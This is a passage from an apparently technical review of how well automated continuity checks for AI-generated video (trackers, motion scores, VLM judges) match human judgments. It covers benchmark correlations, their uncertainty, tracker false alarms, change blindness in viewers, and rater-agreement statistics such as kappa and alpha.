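A score's correlation with human preferences can differ greatly between text-driven and control-driven video generators. MBench's lighting score had a correlation of −0.49 for the text-driven generators and 0.71 for the control-driven ones. A correlation published for one kind of generator therefore doesn't reliably predict how well the score will rank generators of another kind.

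Zhang and colleagues report precision and recall for one part of MBench, the VLM check for the required event. Against 400 human annotations, precision was 65 percent and recall was 90 percent. For the videos of people, both were 73 percent, so according to the annotators, about one in four of those that passed the check did not contain the event. Unlike the identity correlations, these figures describe decisions about individual videos.

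*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine generators by turning or moving the camera away from a scene and bringing it back, sometimes several times. It compared what was visible on each return with the start of the video. For six scores covering people, objects and surroundings, blinded raters agreed with the software on 78.5 to 92.5 percent of video pairs. The model-level correlations varied much more, from 0.301 for the depth of the surroundings to 0.988 for their general appearance.

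The depth score agreed with raters on at least 78.5 percent of pairs but ranked the generators poorly. One likely reason is that five of the nine generators had average depth scores between 0.61 and 0.68, so small errors could easily change their order. A weak correlation across generators doesn't always mean that a score is poor at comparing individual videos.

Pairwise agreement also depends on which videos are paired. In *WorldMemBench*, average identity scores ranged from 0.02 for one generator to 0.83 for another. Given one video from each, most scores would rank the two in the same order as most people. Agreement would probably be lower for two videos from the same generator, which is closer to a continuity flag's task.

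Zhou and colleagues also tested a VLM that answers eight questions about how an event develops while the camera is turned away. Across 50 instances, its overall score correlated at 0.732 with human judgments. But if the VLM classifies the event as never having started, all eight answers score zero. Some of the agreement may therefore come from recognising whether the event began, which is easier than detecting that an object has changed or vanished.

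### How uncertain the correlations are

A correlation across a handful of generators is uncertain even when it rests on hundreds of comparisons. A standard approximation, based on Fisher's transformation, gives a 95 percent range:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(\rho) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The ranges below, which are not published results, come from applying this formula to the published correlations, with $n$ as the number of generators or other systems.

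| Score | Systems | Correlation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersistBench, permanence | 12 | 0.944 | 0.81 to 0.98 |
| PersistBench, motion | 12 | 0.566 | −0.01 to 0.86 |
| PersistBench, appearance | 12 | 0.986 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| MBench, identity, text-driven | 8 | 0.86 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
| MBench, identity, control-driven | 6 | 0.71 | −0.24 to 0.97 |

The PersistBench correlations for permanence and appearance are strong even at the bottom of their ranges. The motion correlation could be anything from absent to strong, and so could MBench's identity correlation for control-driven generators. For text-driven generators, the identity correlation could be anything from modest to nearly perfect. The difference between 0.86 for text-driven generators and 0.71 for control-driven ones therefore does not show that the identity score works better for text-driven generators.

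Narrowing these ranges would take more generators. With 40, a correlation of 0.86 would have a range of about 0.75 to 0.92. Collecting more judgments on the same generators would make each win ratio more reliable but would do little to narrow the ranges.

The formula is only approximate for ranks and small samples. It also treats the generators as independent and randomly chosen, although many share components or training methods, and researchers pick them by hand. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the formula gives.

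### TRAJAN: agreement on generators and on single videos

*Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (Allen, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of agreement for the same score. Its system, TRAJAN, measures how natural the motion in a video is. It has no list of objects and does not check whether a particular object, such as a cup, is present.

A point tracker called BootsTAPIR follows many points through the video. TRAJAN then compresses a set of these tracks into a fixed-size block of numbers. From that block and the position of one other point at a single moment, it reconstructs the rest of that point's track. Allen and colleagues trained it on real motion, so it should reconstruct unnatural motion less accurately. If fingers melt into one another, for example, their points may move in ways that the surrounding motion doesn't predict.

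The score, called Average Jaccard, measures how closely the reconstructed tracks match those from BootsTAPIR. For a given distance limit:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ counts visible points that TRAJAN places within the limit. $FP$ counts points it marks as visible that are either hidden or placed too far away. $FN$ counts visible points that it marks as hidden or places too far away. The final score averages the result over several distance limits. These counts compare TRAJAN with another tracker's output, so they differ from the counts of correct flags, false alarms and missed errors in a validation against human judgments.

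Allen and colleagues took the videos for their human study from two existing collections. They used videos from 11 generators in EvalCrafter, and videos of solid objects interacting from eight generators in VideoPhy. Three raters from a pool of ten judged each video for consistency of motion and appearance, realism, and the realism of interactions between objects. Because some people use more of a rating scale than others, the researchers rescaled each rater's answers before combining them.

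Across the 11 EvalCrafter generators, TRAJAN's score had a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with rated realism. The formula above gives a range of about 0.65 to 0.97. Video-level agreement, which compares scores and ratings for individual videos, was much weaker:

| What raters judged | EvalCrafter videos | VideoPhy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of motion | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Consistency of appearance | 0.29 | 0.32 |
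| Realism | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Realism of interactions | 0.19 | 0.09 |

These were still among the best results in the study. A simpler measure, which predicts the next frame from the motion between frames and checks the error, reached 0.25 for realism on EvalCrafter. VideoMAE, a general video model, reached 0.04. Disagreement among the raters also lowers the correlation that any automated score can reach.

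A correlation of 0.27 is not much help in judging a single video. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves, TRAJAN and the raters would agree on which of two random videos is more realistic about 59 percent of the time. If people considered the worst 5 percent of videos faulty and the software flagged the 5 percent with the lowest scores, only about 13 percent of the flags would be correct, compared with 5 percent for flags placed at random. The real figure could be higher if a score is especially good at detecting severe errors, or lower if it misses them, as TRAJAN did with a glass that collapsed smoothly into a table.

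As early as 2023, EvalCrafter included a face-consistency score that correlated only weakly with human ratings.

The amount of motion can also distort a comparison. Allen and colleagues found that in the original EvalCrafter ratings, people mostly scored videos with more motion lower, however realistic the motion looked. A generator that produces nearly still videos could therefore get high ratings and also raise few continuity flags, because still objects are easy to track. The rankings by human rating and by flag count would then match even if the flags were poor at finding errors.

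To reduce this effect, Allen and colleagues grouped videos by amount of motion and calculated correlations within the groups with the most motion. In those groups, TRAJAN's average correlation with rated temporal consistency was 0.33, compared with 0.08 for the frame-prediction measure. Someone validating a continuity flag could do the same by comparing only clips with similar amounts of motion.

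TRAJAN can also show where and when its reconstruction fails, which is closer to what a flag does. In one example, its score drops while a glove changes shape, and the points it reconstructs worst lie on and around the glove. The example is promising, but the paper does not report how often such drops match errors that people have marked.

### How averaging produces the gap

A score can rank generators perfectly and still rank individual videos poorly, as in this invented example with three generators and four videos from each. Raters and software each ranked all 12 videos, giving 12 points to the best and 1 to the worst. Each cell shows the raters' points, then the software's.

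| Generator | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 / 4 | 10 / 7 | 6 / 11 | 2 / 9 | 7.5 / 7.75 |
| B | 11 / 12 | 8 / 3 | 4 / 5 | 3 / 6 | 6.5 / 6.5 |
| C | 9 / 10 | 7 / 8 | 5 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 5.5 / 5.25 |

The raters' and the software's average scores both rank model A first, B second and C third, so the model-level correlation is 1. Across the 12 videos, the correlation is only 0.29. The software overrates some of A's videos and underrates others, and most of these mistakes cancel out in the average.

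Suppose the three videos that raters score lowest are the ones they consider faulty, and the software flags the three videos it scores lowest. The faulty videos are the last video from each of A, B and C. The software flags the second video from B and the last two from C, so it finds only one of the three errors. Precision and recall are both 33 percent, while flagging three videos at random would give 25 percent on average.

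With more videos per generator, the gap can grow. Imagine a score that reflects which generator made a video but contains no information about which of that generator's videos are better. If its correlation with ratings across single videos is $r$, its correlation after averaging $m$ videos from each generator is roughly:

$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

With a single-video correlation of 0.27 and 24 videos from each generator, the result is 0.90. TRAJAN could therefore get both of its realism results even if its score were useless for finding the bad videos from any one generator. The score is probably better than that, but we can't tell how much better from the two correlations.

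A more useful test for a flag is to calculate the correlation separately for each generator's videos. A team that uses only one generator gains nothing from a score that mainly separates good generators from bad ones.

Studies like PersistBench's could provide some of the missing evidence with little extra work. They could use their existing comparisons to report how often raters preferred the video with the higher permanence score, including when both systems had similar averages. To measure precision and recall, researchers would also need to ask raters whether the object in each video disappears without an explanation.

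## Which errors people notice and trackers miss, and the reverse

Precision and recall measure how often flags and people disagree, but not why. Software that misses a melting glass needs a different fix from software that misses a hat because it wasn't configured to track hats. A flag that no viewer agrees with may be a tracking mistake, or it may mark a real error that the viewers overlooked, in which case the software doesn't need fixing.

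### The beer glass that sinks into the table

One generated clip in the TRAJAN study shows a beer glass that collapses into the table and disappears. Raters gave the clip poor marks on every question about consistency and realism. It scored well on every automated metric that Allen and colleagues tested, including their own.

TRAJAN scores a video by how well it can reconstruct the path of one point from the paths of others. When a glass sinks into a table, the points on it move smoothly, so their paths are easy to reconstruct. A score that predicts each frame from the motion in an earlier one has the same weakness, because smooth motion leaves little difference between the predicted frame and the actual one. Neither score takes into account that glasses don't sink into tables. Allen and colleagues conclude that better scores will have to model both how objects move and how they should move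 under the laws of physics.

TRAJAN's score may also leave out the glass once it has vanished. Average Jaccard uses only points that either the point tracker or the reconstruction marks as visible. If both mark the points on the vanished glass as hidden, those points no longer affect the score, however long the glass is missing. Even during the collapse, they are a small share of the total. If 4 percent of the points lie on the glass and their score falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the score for the whole video falls only to about 0.88.

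The glass is only one example, and the paper doesn't count how many other clips fail this way. The failure also comes from scores that have no list of objects. A flag based on SAM 2 could track the glass by name, and would probably get an empty mask once the glass was gone. Since nothing blocks the view of the table, the rule for the missing cup would mark the glass as vanished. The flag would fail only if the mask covered something else, such as a stain where the glass had been.

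### The blob that still has a mask

That kind of failure does occur, as in the two PersistBench examples in which SAM 2 kept following an unrecognisable blob.

The software first looks for the region of the generated frame that best matches the object in the real reference video. SAM 2 then tracks that region through the following frames. He and colleagues count a frame as tracked if the mask isn't empty, so the check doesn't depend on what the mask contains. If the object gradually decays into a blob, each frame still looks much like the one before, so the tracker can keep following it. A viewer can compare the blob with how the object looked at the start, or with how such objects normally look.

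The VLM in PersistBench rejected both blobs, but it can miss other errors. Its instructions are to accept changes in colour, texture and details of shape as long as the object remains recognisable, so a red cup that turns blue would probably pass. It also starts by checking at most 16 frames of the video. When two neighbouring samples get the same answer, the software gives that answer to every frame between them. In the 192-frame cup clip, the samples would be about 13 frames apart, so the VLM could miss a cup that melted and recovered within half a second.

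In the example of the lost tree, the VLM was wrong and SAM 2 was right. Someone building a flag can learn from such disagreements by storing the two outputs separately. A mask that the VLM rejects suggests a degraded object. An empty mask when the VLM still detects the object suggests that either a look-alike is nearby or the tracker has lost an object still in view. PersistBench can't supply this second signal in normal use, because it marks frames with an empty mask as absent without running the VLM.

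### Slow drift, look-alikes and untracked objects

A tracker can miss slow identity drift for the same reason it can miss the blob. Suppose a cup turns into a mug over 192 frames, its embedding rotating at a steady rate, and the cosine distance between the first and last frames is 0.60, an angle of about 66 degrees. Between neighbouring frames the embedding turns by only about a third of a degree, a cosine distance of about 0.00002, which is far below DynSC-Eval's threshold of 0.35 for a sudden change. A tracker that keeps updating its stored picture of the cup can also miss the change, because each update moves the picture towards the mug.

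DynSC-Eval compares each frame with the start of the track, which reveals drift. But a woman's embedding also moves away from the first one when she turns her head or walks into shadow. Comparing frames in which her pose and lighting are similar would reduce this problem, if the clip contains such frames.

An exchange between look-alikes can leave no gap in the tracks. If two waiters in identical jackets cross in the middle of a generated clip and each ends up with the other's face, the tracker may keep each label on the same jacket. An embedding of the whole body may hardly change either, because it mostly describes the jacket. A separate check on faces would catch the exchange if the faces are large and sharp enough. A viewer who has been following one waiter's face also has a good chance of seeing it, but a viewer who is watching the tray may not.

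Rules for choosing which objects to track also leave some errors unflagged. PersistBench asks a VLM to pick the objects, and its instructions for static objects exclude anything very large, too small to see, or without clear edges, such as mountains, snow and water. These exclusions make sense for a benchmark that needs clean masks, but a flag that used them could miss a lake vanishing from the background, which many viewers would notice.

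Small objects can be on the list and still get little coverage. ITTO is a test set for point trackers, which Demler, Chauhan and Gkioxari (2025), in *Is This Tracker On?*, built from real videos. For each moving object, they choose a number of points that depends on its area:

$$p=\max\left(1,\left\lfloor 50\times\frac{\text{area of the object}}{\text{area of the frame}}\right\rfloor\right)$$

Suppose a continuity flag assigns ten tracking points to a woman who fills 20 percent of the frame and one to a cup that fills 0.5 percent. Tracking the cup would then depend on a single spot, which disappears from view whenever the cup turns. A fixed minimum number of points for each object would be safer.

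### False alarms on real footage

Real, unedited footage shows how often trackers fail when nothing is wrong with the video. ITTO has 72 such videos, some from head-mounted cameras. Annotators marked each point's position in two rounds. Demler and colleagues tested this method on synthetic videos with known positions, and after the second round 88.3 percent of the marks were within two pixels of the correct position.

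The ITTO videos are deliberately hard. On average, a point comes back into view 5.86 times, compared with 0.10 times in TAP-Vid Davis, an older test set. CoTracker3, the point tracker used in MotionInsight, has an Average Jaccard of 64.4 out of 100 on the older set and 35.5 on ITTO, according to the paper's tables (its introduction gives 42.0). Unlike the score in TRAJAN, this one compares the tracker's output with human marks.

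The next table gives CoTracker3's results for different kinds of points. Speed is a point's average movement from one frame to the next, as a share of the picture's diagonal.

| Points in ITTO | Average Jaccard | Frames with correct visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly still (under 0.5%) | 55.9 | 86.1% |
| Fast (5% or more) | 13.7 | 75.7% |
| Never come back into view | 50.1 | 88.7% |
| Come back once or twice | 23.7 | 72.4% |
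| Come back three times or more | 13.7 | 65.9% |

A point moving at 5 percent of the diagonal per frame crosses the width of a 1280 by 720 picture in about three quarters of a second. For points that fast, the overall score falls sharply while visibility suffers much less, so the tracker is often following the wrong place. That would probably produce false continuity flags for jumps and changes of identity. For points that keep reappearing, the tracker is wrong about visibility in a third of all frames, which is the kind of mistake that makes an object seem to vanish.

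Short occlusions are enough to cause this. For points that reappear three times or more, each occlusion lasts only 12.46 frames on average, well within the stretch of video these trackers process at once. Demler and colleagues also found that, with most trackers, a track that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong for the rest of the video. Requiring a longer absence before flagging would not remove such a false alarm, because the tracker's record looks like that of a cup that never came back. Searching for the object again after the occlusion might remove it, and the paper recommends some form of restart or longer memory.

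TAPNext has a lower average score than CoTracker3 on ITTO, but for points that reappear three or more times, it predicts visibility correctly in 82.5 percent of frames, so it may be better for flagging vanished objects in busy scenes. None of these figures is a false-alarm rate for a flag, because a flag can combine many points on one object and ordinary clips are easier to track.

Tracking whole people or objects also involves a choice between broken tracks and mixed ones. *Identity-Consistent Analysis of Long-Shot Windsurfing Video* (Braun and Mühlenberend, 2026) describes software that cuts a separate video of each surfer out of footage filmed from the shore. The surfers are small, the camera swings widely and the sails often overlap. The test used 21 videos with 88 surfers and gave each tracker the same 41,004 correctly placed boxes, so the trackers only had to work out which boxes belonged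 to the same surfer.

| Tracker | Tracks for 88 surfers | Excess fragments | Tracks that mix surfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-SORT | 165 | 845 | 9 |
| BoT-SORT | 142 | 244 | 16 |
| The paper's own system | 95 | 42 | 9 |

A break in a track can look like one surfer vanishing and another appearing. But OC-SORT's 845 fragments would not all cause false alarms, because most are single frames, which a flag with a 12-frame minimum would often ignore. OC-SORT left nearly 800 boxes (1.9 percent) without a track, and the study counts each one as a separate fragment. The 165 tracks for 88 surfers are a better measure of how often a surfer's track broke.

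The paper's own system breaks far fewer tracks because it processes the whole recording before joining pieces into tracks. But nine of its 95 tracks still contain more than one surfer, and these occur in seven of the 21 videos. An appearance check that detected each change of surfer would falsely flag a third of these real videos for identity errors.

The check would often miss these errors. Braun and Mühlenberend traced most of the remaining wrong joins to crossings, nearly identical sails and boxes that contained both surfers. The wrong surfer could be the better match in time, position, size and colour. They tried rejecting joins that were only slightly better than the alternative, but this removed many more correct joins than wrong ones. In a generated video, a wrong join of this kind could also hide a real disappearance, as with the second red cup on the table.

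Braun and Mühlenberend describe the test as a diagnostic on the videos they used for development. They also smoothed the boxes using the correct identities, which gave the tracker information it would not normally have. Error rates on new footage could well be higher.

PersistBench reports much more favourable results, with permanence scores between 99.62 and 99.99 percent on real reference videos. But He and colleagues had already discarded objects that became very small, filled most of the picture, or had tracks that broke partway through. They selected 2,000 pairs of videos from about 24,000 clips. Because of this filtering, the scores are weak evidence of how well the method would handle an object such as a cup in a crowded kitchen.

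Blur and turned faces probably cause false alarms as well, although neither ITTO nor the windsurfing study measures them separately. Blur removes detail that an embedding relies on, and a face in profile shows different features than it does from the front, so both can increase the distance from the reference even when the person hasn't changed. A viewer who watches the person turn has no reason to report an error. Waiting to flag an error until the face is sharp and turned towards the camera again can avoid many of these false alarms.

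### Real errors that viewers overlook

Viewers don't report some flagged errors because they miss changes that are obvious once pointed out, an effect psychologists call change blindness. Levin and Simons (1997), in *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures*, made short films in which a single actor performs a simple action. In one film, the actor walks through an empty classroom and starts to sit down, then the film cuts to a closer view of a different actor finishing the movement. Only 33 percent of the 40 viewers reported the change, although the two actors were easy to tell apart and nobody else was on screen.

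If a video generator changed a person's face across a cut, a check that compared faces would probably flag it. Whether that flag counted as correct would depend on the raters. If each of three raters independently had a 33 percent chance of noticing the change, at least two would notice it only 26 percent of the time. A majority vote would then count about three in four correct flags as false alarms.

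Davies and Hine showed people a video of a burglary in which the person playing the burglar changed partway through. According to *Change Blindness: The Influence of Positive Mood on Change Detection in Visual Scenes*, 61 percent failed to notice.

The effect also occurs without a cut or a screen. In an experiment on a university campus, a man with a map asked each of 15 passers-by for directions. Two people then carried a door between him and the passer-by, blocking the view for about a second, and a different man continued the conversation. Only 7 of the passers-by noticed. The door hid the moment of the change, as the pillar did in the cup example.

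That hidden moment is central to the explanation in *Change blindness*, a review by the same two psychologists (Simons and Levin, 1997). A sudden change in one part of the view normally draws the eye to it, and without that cue people tend to miss the change. In one type of experiment, two versions of a picture alternate with a blank screen between them. Viewers almost never see the difference at the first alternation, and sometimes still haven't found it after nearly a minute. Without the blank screen, they find it easily.

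The film experiments are a poor guide to how many viewers will miss a cup that vanishes from a woman's hand in full view, because its disappearance is a sudden local change. They are more relevant when an object changes across a cut, behind an obstacle or while the whole picture jolts. Viewers may miss slow drift because it involves no sudden change, which is much the same reason that software comparing neighbouring frames misses it.

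People also find changes to objects that are central to a scene sooner than changes to objects that interest them less, and they are more likely to notice a change to an object that doesn't belong in the scene. Simons and Levin quote the film editor Edward Dmytryk's estimate that viewers watching an actor's eyes will miss a mismatched hand nine times out of ten. That figure comes from professional experience, but a rater who is watching the woman's face while her cup disappears is in the same position as those viewers.

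Professional films contain many such errors. The review mentions chess pieces that disappear from one shot to the next in *Ace Ventura: When Nature Calls*, and toy blocks that come and go between shots in *Goodfellas*. It claims that almost every cut has some continuity mistake. A developer testing flags on edited films therefore can't assume that every flag is false, as one can with unedited footage.

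Later research suggests that people also miss small errors of timing. Vanderbilt University's *Q&A* (2022) with Levin discusses an article on edits that cut from the start of an action to its end. According to the article's title, viewers "do not default to awareness of small spatiotemporal inconsistencies". The Psychonomic Society's *Now you don’t see me, and now you still don’t see me* describes other experiments, in which video clips skipped forward or backward while viewers were moving their eyes. People often missed the skips, especially the forward ones. A tracker might raise several flags at once for such a skip, because every moving object changes position. Skips in generated videos aren't timed to eye movements, so people would probably notice them more often than in these experiments.

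These experiments all used filmed material, and Levin and Simons's films were brief, so the percentages may not hold for generated video. People who suspect that a video is generated may search it for faults, but if it has many other faults, those may distract them from a missing cup. The generated-video datasets described earlier give only indirect evidence of what people notice unprompted, because their annotators were asked to assess the videos for faults.

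A more direct counterpart would start with a generated clip that has no visible continuity error. An editor would remove the cup in one copy while it is in plain view, and in another while it is behind the pillar. Each viewer would see only one version and then describe anything odd about it. The difference between the groups would show how much the pillar helps hide the error. Researchers could compare the results with those from a filmed version of the same scene.

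### Showing the flagged moment again

A second viewing can separate the tracker's mistakes from errors that viewers missed. It works like the two-part labelling form described earlier, except that in the second part viewers rewatch each flagged moment.

1. The rater watches the whole clip once and reports anything that seems wrong.
2. The software shows a still from before the flagged moment, with the object outlined. For the missing cup, this could be frame 45, about a second before the woman goes behind the pillar.
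3. The outline disappears, and the clip plays from that frame to about a second after the error should be visible, here frame 135. The rater may replay it or slow it down.
4. The rater describes what happens to the object and then chooses "error", "not an error" or "cannot tell".

Slow drift is almost invisible in a replay of a few seconds, so the rater should instead see an early and a late frame side by side, with similar pose and lighting.

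Each flag then gets one of three main results:

- **Noticed unaided:** the rater reported this error after the first viewing.
- **Seen when shown:** the rater missed it the first time but calls it an error on the second viewing.
- **Not an error:** the rater sees the flagged moment and finds nothing wrong.

"Cannot tell" stays separate, because adding it to any of the other three groups would hide the rater's uncertainty. Raters should not be able to move an error into the "noticed unaided" group after the second viewing, because people may say they noticed a change only once they are asked about it. In a second version of the campus experiment, with the two men dressed as construction workers, 3 of 12 passers-by first reported nothing unusual, then said they had noticed the switch when asked directly. None of these three people could accurately describe a difference between the men.

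Pointing at an object can also suggest to raters that something is wrong with it, so the second viewing needs control moments that point raters to unflagged objects, including some in real, unedited clips. The share of real-clip controls that raters call errors can be used to correct for this bias.

Suppose there are 100 flags. Raters noticed 40 errors unaided, saw 25 more when shown and called the other 35 not errors. They also called 10 percent of the real-clip controls errors. If $x$ of the 60 flags that nobody reported unaided are real errors, and raters recognise every real error once they see it, then:

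$$25 = x + 0.10\,(60-x)$$

This gives $x \approx 21$, so about four of the 25 errors that raters saw once they were pointed out are probably the result of suggestion. Precision is 40 percent counting only errors that people notice unaided, and about 61 percent counting all real errors. A developer can report both figures.

When a rater answers "not an error", a short follow-up question about why can help identify what caused the false flag. If the rater says the object is still there, the tracker lost it. If the rater says the object is hidden or has left the picture, the rule for excusing absences needs work. If the rater says the person only turned around or moved into shadow, the appearance check is too strict. At 20 seconds per flag and one flag per clip, having three raters each review the 135 flagged clips from the earlier example would take a little over two hours of rater time in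 total.

When a rater reports an error that the software missed, the researcher can check the tracker's record at the time the rater marked. If the object has no track, the list of objects to track left it out. If its mask continues undisturbed, the tracker may have followed a blob or a look-alike. If the mask is empty but the software raised no flag, either the absence was shorter than the limit or the rule excused it.

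### Likely responses by type of error

The entries for people describe a first viewing, when viewers haven't been told what to look for. "Measurement" means a study counted responses or tracking errors, though often in filmed or real footage. "Example" means one or two published cases, and "reasoning" means the entry follows from how the software or human attention works.

| What happens in the video | Likely human response | Likely tracker response | Basis |
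|---|---|---|---|
| An object collapses smoothly into a surface | Finds it unrealistic | Motion scores stay high; a mask-based flag may fire once the object has gone | People and motion scores: example from Allen and colleagues. Mask-based flag: reasoning |
| An object decays into a blob | Notices if the object matters to the scene | The mask continues, so there is no "vanished" flag | Tracker: two examples from He and colleagues. People: reasoning |
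| An object blinks out in full view | Often notices, especially if it is central | Flags it if the absence exceeds the limit | Reasoning |
| A person or object changes slowly | May overlook it | Comparing neighbouring frames misses it; comparing with the start finds it | Tracker: measurement on drawn shapes in DynSC-Eval. People: reasoning |
| A different person takes over at a cut | Often overlooks it | A face check across the cut flags it if both faces are clear | People: measurement on film by Levin and Simons. Tracker: reasoning |
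| A person changes while something blocks the view | Often overlooks it | An appearance check flags it if the tracker links the two views | People: measurement in a live encounter. Tracker: reasoning |
| Two look-alikes exchange faces or other details | Notices only if watching those details | Labels may continue smoothly, with no flag | Reasoning, supported by wrong joins that Braun and Mühlenberend counted in real footage |
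| An object outside the tracked list vanishes | Notices if it matters to the scene | No flag | Reasoning |
| An object passes behind things repeatedly and returns unchanged | No complaint | May mark it as vanished | Tracker: measurement of points by Demler and colleagues. People: reasoning |
| An object moves very fast | No complaint | May follow the wrong place and report a jump or a change of identity | Tracking errors: measurement by Demler and colleagues. Resulting flags and people: reasoning |
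| Similar people cross without any error | No complaint | May break or mix their tracks; a false flag follows if the software detects the change | Tracking errors: measurement by Braun and Mühlenberend. Resulting flags and people: reasoning |
| A face turns away or blurs | No complaint | May report a change of identity | Reasoning |
| The video skips slightly in time | Often overlooks it if the eyes are moving | May raise several flags at once | People: measurement on film, described by the Psychonomic Society. Tracker: reasoning |

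## How disagreement among raters limits the ground truth

Raters often disagree about a clip, and a flag can't match all of them. If a flag has a measured recall of 75 percent, some of the missing 25 percent may come from the labels rather than the software. Researchers can estimate how much if they know how often raters disagree and why.

### Why raters disagree

Some raters miss an error because they are looking elsewhere, such as at a woman's face when a cup vanishes. Showing raters the moment again usually reduces this kind of disagreement.

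Raters can also see the same thing but disagree about whether it is worth reporting. If the cup flickers for five frames, one person may report it while another thinks it too minor to mention. A rater with a low threshold tends to report more errors on every kind of clip. Allen and colleagues had a related problem in the pilot for their TRAJAN study. Many answers on a 0-to-100 slider were at one end or the other, so they asked the raters to use the whole range. Rescaling each person's answers can correct for such habits on a slider, but yes-or-no answers can't be rescaled.

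Raters also disagree when they interpret the question differently. Allen and colleagues found that some raters gave high marks for consistent motion to videos in which objects or the camera jittered. Some also rated a video as realistic when each frame looked fine but the frames didn't follow from one another. Raters marked a clip of dogs playing poker as inconsistent, apparently because the scene was absurd, even though the dogs moved plausibly and kept their appearance.

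If raters all misunderstand what they are judging in the same way, the mistake won't make them disagree. Allen and colleagues gave their raters feedback on jitter and mismatched frames after the VideoPhy videos and before the EvalCrafter ones, but raters differed from one another by nearly the same amount in both sets. The videos differed, so the comparison is loose, but feedback can correct what raters are judging without making them agree more.

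Finally, some clips are ambiguous. If the woman could have put the cup down behind the pillar, replaying the clip won't settle the question, because the video doesn't show what happened there. One way to find these clips is to clarify the question, let all the raters replay the moment, and see whether they still disagree. Any remaining disagreement probably comes from the clip or from a real difference in standards.

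### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two raters can agree often just because both usually say "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the invented example below, raters A and B judge whether something vanished in each of 100 clips.

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| **A says yes** | 14 | 6 |
| **A says no** | 6 | 74 |

They agree on 88 clips. Each says "yes" to 20 percent of the clips, so if their answers were unrelated, they would both say "yes" 4 percent of the time and both say "no" 64 percent of the time. That makes 68 percent agreement by chance. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance:

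$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.88-0.68}{1-0.68} \approx 0.63$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for anything worse.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters. It also works with rating scales and when some raters skipped some clips:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between scores for the same clip, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole set. The next table shows invented scores from two raters for two sets of four clips.

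| | Clips of mixed quality | Good clips only |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Clip 2 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 |
| Clip 3 | 2 and 3 | 5 and 4 |
| Clip 4 | 1 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| $D_o$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $D_e$ | 6.14 | 0.43 |
| Alpha | 0.92 | −0.17 |

In both sets, the raters differ by one point on two clips and agree on the others. Alpha is much lower for the good clips because their scores vary so little that a one-point disagreement is as large as the differences between clips. An alpha measured on a mixture of terrible, mediocre and real videos may therefore not hold for clips from one good generator.

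### Why rare errors defeat raw agreement

If two raters each mark 2 percent of clips at random, they will agree on 96 percent of them. An agreement figure in the high nineties is therefore no evidence that raters can recognise a rare error.

In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) studied robot controllers that generate a short video forecast of what will happen next. Two vision-language models (VLMs) independently labelled 864 of these forecasts, but nobody has checked their labels against human judgments.

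| What the annotators labelled | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which object moves | 59.1% | 0.398 |
| Whether the robot may have released an object | 93.4% | 0.026 |
| Whether an object is missing | 97.7% | 0.000 |
| Whether an object appears that should not be there | 98.5% | 0.231 |

The two models agreed on "missing object" in 844 forecasts and disagreed in 20. Kappa was exactly zero, most likely because one model gave the same answer every time. The other might have found 20 missing objects, none of which the first model confirmed. The models agreed much less often on which object moves, at 59.1 percent, but this agreement is further above chance.

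These results don't show how well people would agree on whether an object is missing. But the same arithmetic applies to people, so a continuity study could easily report 98 percent agreement between raters who never agreed that an object was missing.

Kappa is also flawed because it depends on the base rate, even when the raters are equally good. Suppose two raters each catch 80 percent of faulty clips and wrongly mark 3 percent of good ones, and their mistakes are independent.

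| Faulty clips per 1,000 | Raw agreement | Kappa | One rater's reports that the other confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81% | 0.61 | 77% |
| 100 | 92% | 0.56 | 61% |
| 20 | 94% | 0.27 | 30% |

As errors become rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa falls, even if the raters are just as good. A kappa of 0.27 on everyday clips may therefore reflect the same quality of rating as a kappa of 0.61 on an even mix. The last column is the easiest to interpret because it shows how often a second rater confirms a reported error. A validation should report that share along with kappa and the base rate.

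### VidMotion: trained annotators and one volunteer

Three trained annotators scored each VidMotion video. Zhan and colleagues report an alpha of 0.798 for object consistency, 0.685 for motion continuity and 0.743 for physical plausibility. Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values down to 0.667. By that standard, the object consistency scores are just short of reliable, and the motion continuity scores barely support tentative conclusions.

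Agreement on the causes of failure is harder to compare. For each pair of annotators, Zhan and colleagues divided the number of causes both had selected by the number at least one had selected. The average was 0.61. Their evaluator, MotionInsight, scored 0.58 on the same measure when they compared its explanations with the final labels. The two scores are close, but the final labels exclude contested causes because they keep only those that all three annotators chose.

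Zhan and colleagues also asked a volunteer who had not taken part in the labelling or its training to score the test videos. The table shows how well the volunteer's scores and MotionInsight's correlate with the trained annotators' average scores. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's and Kendall's use their order. Each cell lists the volunteer's result first, then MotionInsight's.

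| What they judged | Spearman | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object consistency | 0.732 / 0.761 | 0.774 / 0.750 | 0.671 / 0.667 |
| Motion continuity | 0.614 / 0.633 | 0.684 / 0.625 | 0.580 / 0.563 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.766 / 0.727 | 0.804 / 0.718 | 0.692 / 0.622 |

MotionInsight scores higher than the volunteer only on Spearman's correlation, and only for object consistency and motion continuity. The volunteer scores higher in every other comparison, so a claim that the software beats a human would depend on which correlation the writer chose.

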